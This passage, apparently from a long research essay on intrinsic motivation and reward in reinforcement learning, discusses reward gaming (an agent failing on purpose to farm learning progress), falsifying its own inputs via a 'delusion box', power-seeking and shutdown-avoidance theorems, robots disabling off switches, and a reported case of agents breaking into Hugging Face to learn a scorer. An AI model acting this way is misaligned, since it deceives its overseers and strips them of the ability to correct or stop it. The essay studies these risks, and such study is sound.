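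The same problem arises if Alice wants Bob to keep moving in one direction across a grid but doesn't mind which. It disappears if the state includes the direction of his first move, because Alice can then penalise any change of direction. In random tests on small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues found inexpressible sets of policies under nearly all conditions.

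Letting Alice use several rewards at once also helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. But this result applies to one agent that has to satisfy all the rewards, not to an agent whose parts each have their own reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over whole histories, or gambles between them. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such preferences exactly when five conditions hold:

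- **Completeness:** any two options can be compared, even if they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison doesn't change the preference.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
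- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1.

If u is the value of a history, the last condition means that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [ u(A) − u(B) ]

where t·A is history A with step t in front of it.

A simplified form of learning progress breaks this condition. Suppose an agent values a history by the number of times the result changes from one attempt to the next. History A is a single success and history B is a single failure. Neither contains a change, so both are worth 0. If we add a failure to the start of each, A goes from failure to success and is worth 1, while B has two failures and is still worth 0. The left side of the equation is then 1 and the right side is γ(t) × 0, so no γ(t) satisfies it. Adding the previous result to the state solves the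 problem, as it did for Bob's direction.

A limit on damage can violate independence. Suppose a robot wants as much progress as possible but must keep its expected number of breakages at 1 or below. Rough practice gives 3 units of progress and 2 breakages, and gentle practice gives 1 unit and none, so the robot must prefer gentle practice. If a coin toss decides whether it practises at all, rough practice averages 1.5 units and 1 breakage, which is within the limit, and gentle practice averages 0.5 units. The robot then prefers rough practice, although the coin toss affects both options equally.

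If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four conditions are enough. The reward for a step is then the amount by which that step increases the value of the history. Bowling and colleagues call the hypothesis trivially true in this case, but note that such a reward generally requires complete memory, so a limited agent may be unable to compute it. Letting the reward depend on the whole history is the formal version of counting the learner as part of the state, and it has the same weakness.

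Some people reject the conditions themselves. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that encoding a goal as a reward rules out incomparable and incommensurable values. This objection barely applies to the arena agent, because its selector scores every task on a single scale.

These results concern which goals a reward could express, not what a particular agent is doing. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a goal from the behaviour that arises in pursuing it. A sceptic who cites the reward hypothesis therefore shows at most that someone could write a reward for the arena agent's goals.

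### Rewards chosen to serve another measure

Singh and colleagues offer a better account of how intrinsic and extrinsic rewards are related. They separate the reward that guides an agent from the measure by which someone judges it. In evolution, the measure is reproductive success, and the rewards are whatever an animal's brain finds pleasant. For a robot, the measure is the designer's score. The best reward is then

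R* = the reward R for which an agent that learns from R has the highest expected score on the designer's measure

R* would be the designer's own measure if the agent had unlimited computation and full knowledge of its situation, because no other reward could do better. But real agents plan only a short way ahead, know little and learn slowly. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-designed internal reward can compensate for such limits. The designer may therefore get better results by giving the agent a goal that differs from the designer's own.

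Researchers have found such rewards by automatic search. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* describes a program that evolved reward functions for an agent in a small grid world with food and water. The agent learned better with these than with the natural task reward. The paper suggests that the search may be especially useful when the agent may face any of several environments, when the environment changes, or when the agent has little time to learn. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) adjust the reward while the agent is running, using its experience so far.

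On this account, the sceptic is right that curiosity can serve an ordinary score. But the agent pursues a substitute for that score, even when doing so doesn't raise the score.

### A lever and a box

An example shows how similar behaviour can have different causes. An agent has 100 steps. At each step it can press a lever, which always works and gives 1 point, or practise opening a box, which gives nothing. Each attempt raises its success rate with the box by 5 percentage points, so it masters the box in 20 attempts. There is a 50% chance that a user will later assign a task that earns 60 points, but only if the agent can open the box.

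A planner that accounts only for the lever presses it 100 times. A planner that also accounts for the later task gives up 20 points to practise with the box, because the skill is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30 points on average. An agent driven purely by learning progress also goes to the box, since its success rate with the lever can't improve. Once it has mastered the box, it can't make progress on either activity. Suppose it then picks between them at random for the other 80 steps.

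| Agent | Points from the lever | Expected later points | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner that knows only the lever's reward | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Planner that expects unknown future tasks | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Progress-driven agent | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Unrewarded practice is therefore not a sign of intrinsic motivation. The forward-looking planner has no curiosity, and anyone who watched it for the first 20 steps might see exactly what the progress-driven agent does. (It could also practise last, since the order makes no difference to its total.)

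If the chance of the later task falls to 20%, the skill is worth only 12 points, so the planner stops practising while the progress-driven agent carries on. If the box turns out to be welded shut, both eventually give up, the planner because practising will earn no points and the progress-driven agent because its success rate isn't changing.

The example also shows how an intrinsic reward can help a limited agent. An agent that considers only its next step and knows nothing about later tasks would never touch the box if the lever were its only source of reward. If the designer adds 25 points per unit of learning progress, each attempt at the box yields 25 × 0.05 = 1.25, more than the lever. The agent practises for 20 steps, stops improving and then presses the lever 80 times. Its expected score on the original measure is 110, the same as the forward-looking planner's.

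The designer has done the forecasting for the agent. If no task ever required the box, the bonus would make the agent lose 20 points, and because it looks only one step ahead, it couldn't correct the mistake.

### Subtasks that respect the reward

An agent can also invent its own goals and still answer to a single extrinsic reward. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier methods in which an agent learns options by pursuing subtasks that ignore the reward of the main task. Their subtasks keep that reward and add a bonus for stopping in a particular kind of state. Each option maximises

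E[ R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K + γᴷ⁻¹ z(S_K) ]

where K is the step at which the option stops and z(S_K) is the estimated value of the final state plus the bonus. The bonus is for a chosen feature of the state, such as being in a doorway.

They illustrate this with a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and receives 1 point for reaching a goal in the other, with γ = 0.99. It loses 1 point for each step it takes in a field between the start and the hallway. The best route goes around the field and takes 18 steps, so the reward is discounted 17 times and the return is 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.843. Even one step in the field would make the return negative, because the 1-point penalty would come before the 1-point reward and be discounted less.

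The hallway is an obvious subgoal because every route passes through it. An option that takes the shortest path there crosses the field, while a reward-respecting option goes round it. Sutton and colleagues gave a planner accurate models of the actions and of one of the two options. The planner found the optimal route in both cases, but much faster with the reward-respecting option. With the shortest-path option, it was slower than with no option. They suggest this was because the option added computation to every update, or because it was rarely part of a good route.

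The arena agent's driving skill is more like the shortest-path option. The skill's reward depends only on the distance to the subgoal, so if a field between the agent and the tool carried a penalty, that reward would not teach the agent to avoid the field.

Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, make such subtasks part of a proposal for a complete agent, which they call Oak (also written OaK). It works in a loop:

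1. The agent builds features of the state and ranks them by usefulness.
2. It turns each of the highest-ranked features into a reward-respecting subtask.
3. It solves each subtask to get an option, and learns a model of where the option leads and how much reward it collects on the way.
4. It plans with these models to improve its behaviour on the main task.
5. It checks which features, subtasks, options and models have been useful, and replaces the rest.

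If planning never makes use of an option for opening the box, the agent eventually deletes it and tries a subtask for another feature. Because the agent creates its own subtasks, it is autotelic in the sense of Colas and colleagues. Yet the Alberta Plan is explicit that the reward defines the agent's ultimate goal. So being autotelic doesn't exclude being a reward maximiser. (Oak was step 11 of 12 in a provisional research plan, which described its last steps as less concrete, so the plan is evidence of a coherent design and not of a working one.)

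Sutton and colleagues advise building a reward-respecting subtask for a feature only if the feature's contribution to the main task's value is sometimes high and sometimes low. In the lever example, an open box has never contributed anything, so the agent would have no reason to build a subtask for it until a task made the box valuable. The arena has no extrinsic reward, so no feature there would qualify. An agent would need some other motive to learn to move the heavy object before anyone asked it to.

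### A planner that maximises its own progress

The selector in *Control What You Can* does not plan for long-term learning progress. A designer might want to improve it with a planner that maximises total learning progress over thousands of attempts, so that the agent would practise a prerequisite even if it yields little learning progress itself, but this could go badly wrong.

The selector's reward uses the absolute change in competence, so a falling success rate is rewarded as much as a rising one. An agent that can drive perfectly could reach ten targets in a row and then miss ten on purpose. Each miss would replace a success in the ten-attempt average, lowering it by 0.1. If the agent then reached ten more targets, each success would replace a failure and raise the average by 0.1. The agent could repeat this cycle forever and earn 0.1 per attempt, twice the average reward from the 50%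 object.

Over 1,000 attempts, it would collect 100 units. Learning everything in the arena without failing on purpose would earn only 3.5, ignoring chance fluctuations, because competence can rise by 1 each for driving, the tool and the heavy object, and by 0.5 for the 50% object. A far-sighted planner would therefore prefer cycling to learning anything new. If it couldn't fail on purpose, it might still gain by letting a skill decay and then relearning it.

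The loophole closes if declines count against the agent. The changes then cancel, so that the total over T attempts at a task is

(C₁ − C₀) + (C₂ − C₁) + … + (C_T − C_T₋₁) = C_T − C₀

where C is competence. Failing and recovering adds nothing, and with discounting it is a net loss, because the fall comes before the recovery. The agent can increase the total only by ending up with higher measured competence. (If it also chose its own targets, it could still cheat by choosing the spot where it was already standing.)

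However, counting declines as negative progress would hurt the actual selector. It chooses skills using only recent rewards, so it would choose a declining skill less often just when that skill needed practice. Using the absolute value of progress avoids this problem, but it would mislead a selector that took future rewards into account.

The arena agent can't deliberately exploit the loophole. Its selector can choose a task but can't make the attempt fail. Its policies could miss a target, but they are trained on distance to the target and never receive the progress reward. Both safeguards would disappear if a designer trained a single far-sighted learner on absolute progress.

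When the state includes the agent's own competence and memory, the danger is that the agent can change them to get reward, just as it can move a tool. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops the usual assumption that an ideal agent has a perfect record of its past. It points out that a real agent's memory is part of the environment, so the environment can alter it.

### Agents that can falsify their own inputs

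A more direct way to manipulate a reward is to tamper with the signal. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent write its own inputs. They compare four idealised agents, each with a different objective:

| Agent | What it seeks | What it could do with the delusion box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | High reward readings | Set every reading to the maximum |
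| Goal-seeking | Inputs that match a goal | Show itself matching inputs |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its inputs | Make the inputs perfectly regular |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about the environment | Very little, since inputs it wrote itself reveal little about the world |

Ring and Orseau conclude that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves entirely as expected. According to LessWrong's *delusion box* entry, a reinforcement-learning agent's objective depends only on its inputs, so the agent would replace them with whatever indicates maximum reward, regardless of the effect on the outside world.

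They also allow the environment to read and change the agent's program. Under reasonable circumstances, the reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive, meaning to preserve its own code. This makes sense because, once every reward reading is at its maximum, only an interruption to those readings could reduce the total.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares the delusion box with a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current to the reward centres of their own brains. He argues that the comparison is exact only for reinforcement-learning agents, because the others have no reward signal to take control of. This weakens the deflationary argument considerably. Even if all four agents maximise a number, an agent that receives the number through a sensor can tamper with it in ways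 that would not help an agent that calculates how much it has learned about the world.

Learning progress offers less protection than knowledge-seeking. The arena agent judges success from readings of its own position and the positions of the objects. If it could overwrite these readings, it could alternate between reporting ten successes and ten failures without moving. Rewarding progress instead of success would remove the incentive to report success forever, but the agent would still have a reason to falsify its readings.

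In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) develops the fourth type further. He places it halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation and favours simpler ones, and AIXI is an idealised agent that uses such predictions to maximise reward. The knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher and aims to explore its world completely. Orseau proves that it explores optimally in the long run for a certain class of planning horizons.

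This agent still plans to maximise a quantity, much as Plan2Explore plans to maximise disagreement among its predictors. The agent's motivation is also purely knowledge-based. It would open the box beside the lever to find out what happens, but would practise only as much as its investigations required.

If an agent that values information could erase its memory, it might forget facts so that it could learn them again. Relearning a fact would count as a new discovery if the agent measured each discovery against what it believed at the time. If it valued only how much it knew at the end, it would gain nothing by erasing its memory.

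## Control as an end and control as a means

A robot may unlock a door to reach a task on the other side, or to practise with locks. In the first case control of the lock is a means, and a reward-maximising planner would seek it too. In the second case control is the end, and the robot needs nothing from the next room. The arena agent moves the tool as an end when the selector picks the tool, and as a means of moving the heavy object when the selector picks that object.

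The older worry is about control as a means. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have each suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power to achieve their goals. Critics reply that this attributes human instincts to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that the tendency can arise without such instincts, because in many environments power is useful for most of the reward functions an agent could have.

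### Three places to end up

Suppose an agent can leave a room by the left door, where it shuts down for good, or by the right door, which leads to a junction. From the junction it can go to a workshop or a garden and stay there. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the reward of the final place matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three places:

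| Shutdown | Workshop | Garden | Best door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

The right door is best in four cases out of six. The proof takes each reward function under which shutdown is best and swaps the rewards of shutdown and the workshop, which makes the right door best. The right door is therefore best in at least as many cases as shutdown, and it is best in more because it also leads to the garden.

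The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes that an agent can reach. It applies when swapping some states for others turns the smaller set into part of the larger, and the states involved play no part in the agent's other worthwhile long-run options. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller. So if an agent has at least three places where it could stay forever, most permutations favour ending up somewhere other than any given one of them.

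An agent usually can't leave the shutdown state, so agents that are optimal in this sense tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads only to a "game over" screen, while surviving leaves thousands of outcomes possible. If there are 1,000 alternatives to shutdown and each final state has a different reward, shutdown is best in only one of every 1,001 permutations of those rewards.

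Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V\* is the highest value the agent can get from state s with reward function R, and E averages over a range of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it already is. If each place's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. The junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

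Unlike empowerment, this measure takes account of the states the agent passes through on the way. For example, an agent might walk through one of two halls into one of two rooms. If each hall leads to a different room, the agent can reach two places after one step and two after two steps. The same is true in a second building where each hall leads to both rooms, so empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings at both horizons. But the agent can choose the hall and the room independently only in the second building, so it has more power there in Turner and colleagues' sense.

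### From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorem applies to idealised agents. It assumes a finite number of states, full knowledge of the current state and an exactly optimal policy. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises average reward. A related result holds for agents that discount the future, but it requires symmetries that few environments have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partially observable, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise. Their claim that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

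A more serious objection is that the theorem counts reward functions but doesn't account for which ones designers will choose. An engineer who rewards a robot for shutting down on request has deliberately picked one of the minority. Turner and colleagues accept this, but reply that it may be hard to write a reward that avoids the bad incentives. The theorem is therefore a good reason to check a reward for an incentive to avoid shutdown, but not an estimate of how many trained agents will have one.

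An optimal agent does not always take the route with more power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north keeps three final places within reach and has a power of 3/4, while going north-east keeps only two of the three and has a power of 2/3. North-east is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the best final place is usually one of those two and going north would be a detour.

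The task selector in *Control What You Can* falls outside the theorem because it considers only the next attempt and doesn't always pick the best task. But practice can increase an agent's power even if it never plans to gain any. Turner and colleagues also define power relative to the policies an agent knows. If there are five possible final places, each with a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that can only act at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it can reach any three of them at will, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five. An agent that practises for its own sake therefore becomes better at whatever someone later asks of it, including harmful tasks.

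Real systems have also sought control as a means. OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed to do so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This fits the general idea that agents pursue access that helps with their task, though the theorem doesn't cover trained language models.

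### Practising on people and switches

Agents for which control is the aim raise a different concern:

1. An agent motivated by control practises on whatever it can affect.
2. People, their tools and the agent's own off switch are things it can affect.
3. So the agent will practise controlling people, their tools and its off switch.

The second premise is true of a robot in a home or workshop. The first is too broad, and how far it fails depends on the agent's motive and where its goals come from.

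An agent learning to flip an off switch might fail its first ten attempts and then always succeed. Its measured competence would rise from 0 to 100% over the next ten attempts and stay there. The progress signal would then stop, and the selector of Blaes and colleagues would soon choose the switch only in its occasional random picks, which may still be too often for an off switch.

People don't stay mastered in this way. The selector would treat a person who goes along with the agent half the time just like the 50% object, and keep choosing them. Averaging progress over longer periods would fix this, but not for a person who adapts. If the person learns to resist, the agent's success rate falls, and the selector responds by choosing more practice. When the agent finds a new approach, its success rate rises again. The argument for concern is therefore stronger for people than for switches,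 although this follows from the selector's formula and not from an experiment with people.

An agent that maximises empowerment has a more lasting reason to interfere. On the simplified grid, a choice among four moves gives it 2 bits of empowerment. If there is a 50% chance that a person will switch it off before it moves, its empowerment falls to 1 bit, because all its actions have the same result once it is off. Disabling the switch would restore the other bit, and would remain worthwhile for as long as the person might use the switch. The robot would likewise do better with an obedient porter, because the more reliably he opens the door on request, the more control the robot has over it.

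That incentive doesn't necessarily make an agent ambitious. For example, Mantiuk and colleagues' empowerment-seeking agent never left its starting state. To act on the incentive, an agent would also have to look far enough ahead to see what disabling the switch would achieve.

A far-sighted agent that maximised total learning progress would also have a reason to protect itself, since it can't make progress while switched off. Control of the switch would again be a means. In the arena, competence can rise by 3.5 units in total, so if the agent counts only net improvement and has already gained 3 units, it would lose at most 0.5 by being shut down. In a world where there was always more to learn, it would always have a lot to lose. The actual selector doesn't look that far ahead, so it has no such incentive.

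### What a restricted list of goals prevents

Leaving people and switches out of the goal spaces is the simplest safeguard, and it directly blocks the first premise. The arena agent can't practise on anything outside its list of goal spaces, because it can't measure success there and its planner can't set a subgoal there.

However, the list restricts only what the agent aims at. A robot carrying a crate may bump the off switch, and if its rewards don't depend on the switch, it has no reason to avoid bumping it.

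The restriction is also harder to enforce when the agent finds its own goals. Bagaria and colleagues' agent can turn any image patch that explains what made a moment novel into a subgoal, and a warning light beside a switch could easily qualify. When goals are stated in words, a filter might reject every goal that mentions the switch but accept "keep the workshop running overnight", which the agent could achieve by stopping people from using the switch.

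Practice can do damage even when the goal is harmless. If an agent's success rate at carrying glasses rises steadily from 0 to 100% over 200 attempts, it will fail about 100 times. If one failure in twenty breaks a glass, it will break about five before it has mastered the skill. Mistakes in the arena have no lasting effect because every rollout starts with a fresh arrangement, but a kitchen isn't reset between attempts.

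*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) describes open-ended search, in which a system keeps generating new things to try, as an aggressive form of exploration. It suggests borrowing existing remedies such as safe exploration and penalties for side effects. Penalising every change would defeat the purpose of an agent that learns by moving things, so it makes more sense to penalise only changes that can't be undone. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that existing measures of this kind consider what the agent loses, not what people lose. For example, a robot that locks a door and keeps the key can still get through, but the person on the other side can't.

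### Maximising human control instead

If control is worth pursuing for its own sake, a designer could have the agent pursue it on someone else's behalf. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, train an assistant with the reward

R = R₀ + c × (the person's empowerment)

where R₀ covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment. The assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. It tries to make as many outcomes as possible available.

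Their first test was a grid in which heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the person's goal. The main alternative was an assistant that guesses the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
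| --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses between two goals, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Guesses among all spaces on the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference works best with a short, correct list of candidates. Otherwise the assistant sometimes puts a block on the true goal. The person then waits beside it, so the assistant learns nothing more and neither can make progress. An assistant that maximises empowerment avoids this deadlock but takes longer. Du and colleagues also tested a simpler measure, based on how widely the possible final states vary, in an assistant that helped people land a simulated spacecraft. The assistant learned to stabilise the craft, and people succeeded more often.

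Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, extend the idea to several people and replace empowerment with a measure based on goals. A person's power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where V(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they tried, allowing for human error, and the sum covers all the goals they might have. Someone who can reliably attain any one of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the person has 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore favours reliable options.

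To combine several people's power, the robot minimises a quantity that grows with Σ 2^(−W), where W is each person's power in bits and the sum covers everyone affected. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the total exceeds 1 however much power the other gains. This gives the robot a strong incentive not to take away anyone's last choice. The robot also maximises "softly", choosing better actions more often instead of always taking the best one, in case the measure misses something important.

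In all five training runs in a small gridworld, a robot trained this way fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved aside to let a simulated person through, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The 2026 paper also proves results about simple situations. For instance, a robot that expects people to make mistakes 10% of the time would, under one set of assumptions, ask for confirmation once before carrying out an irreversible order.

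### Why a helpful robot may still disable its off switch

A robot whose aim is human power can still seek control as a means. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In their 2026 analysis, the robot would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button. A working destroy button gives the person an extra option, but using it would permanently remove the robot's help. The robot might also disable the pause button if it considered its help very valuable or expected people to pause it often.

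The robot might also leave people with false beliefs about one another if the truth would make them less able to achieve their goals. If it did scientific research, it might gain more power than the people it was helping, because only the robot could understand some of the results. Heitzig and Potham question whether such effects are bad, since they occur only when they raise human power by the robot's measure. But that measure comes from the robot's own model of the world, and a robot that overrates its usefulness would have more reason to disable the buttons people could use to correct it. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

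### When helping one person restricts another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how an assistant affects people it isn't trying to help. They generated 400 layouts of a 5 × 5 grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's three-step empowerment, summed over the run, was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

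| What the assistant can do | Disempowers bystander when maximising the user's empowerment | Disempowers bystander when inferring the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because clearing the way wouldn't help the user. The highest figure, 96%, was for goal inference, whose assistant often froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant using it has less reason to stop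 them.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the definition counts any loss, however small. If the experiments apply this definition literally, an assistant whose average effect on the bystander was the same as that of random actions would score around 50%. The rates for empowerment are therefore weak evidence of a general tendency to disempower bystanders. They do show that maximising one person's control doesn't protect anyone else's, and the individual layouts show how the harm happens.

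In a separate set of 110 layouts, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective left the bystander more empowered in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate is designed for this kind of conflict, but their gridworld contained only one person, so they didn't test whether it protects the weakest person.

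### Goals that appear after the safety check

All of these assistants have a fixed objective. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) consider systems modelled on biological evolution that keep inventing, and ask whether anyone can predictably control their creativity without losing what makes the systems useful. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues more broadly that guidance that worked early on may stop working as a system changes, so people have to keep updating it. It also treats aligning open-ended systems as a distinct problem, because they have no fixed, explicit objective for designers to get right, and their objectives may change over their lifetimes.

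Both papers argue from general considerations, but experiments in small simulated worlds provide some support. In Montezuma's Revenge, Bagaria and colleagues' agent built up about 200 options during training, so a review of its subgoals at the start would have missed nearly all of them. Cloos and colleagues' island agents found a throwing technique that was new to their designers. Neither case involved harm, but in both, agents acquired abilities that nobody had listed beforehand.

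Parts of such an agent can stay the same as its goals change. In the Oak design of Sutton and colleagues, subtasks change while the main reward stays fixed. The arena agent's preferred task changes during training, but the formula that selects it doesn't. Where the rule for choosing goals is fixed, a designer can add a test that every new goal must pass before the agent practises it. The self-challenging system of Zhou, Levine and colleagues already has a filter at this stage, but it rejects only broken tasks, so a harmful task with a working checking program can still pass.
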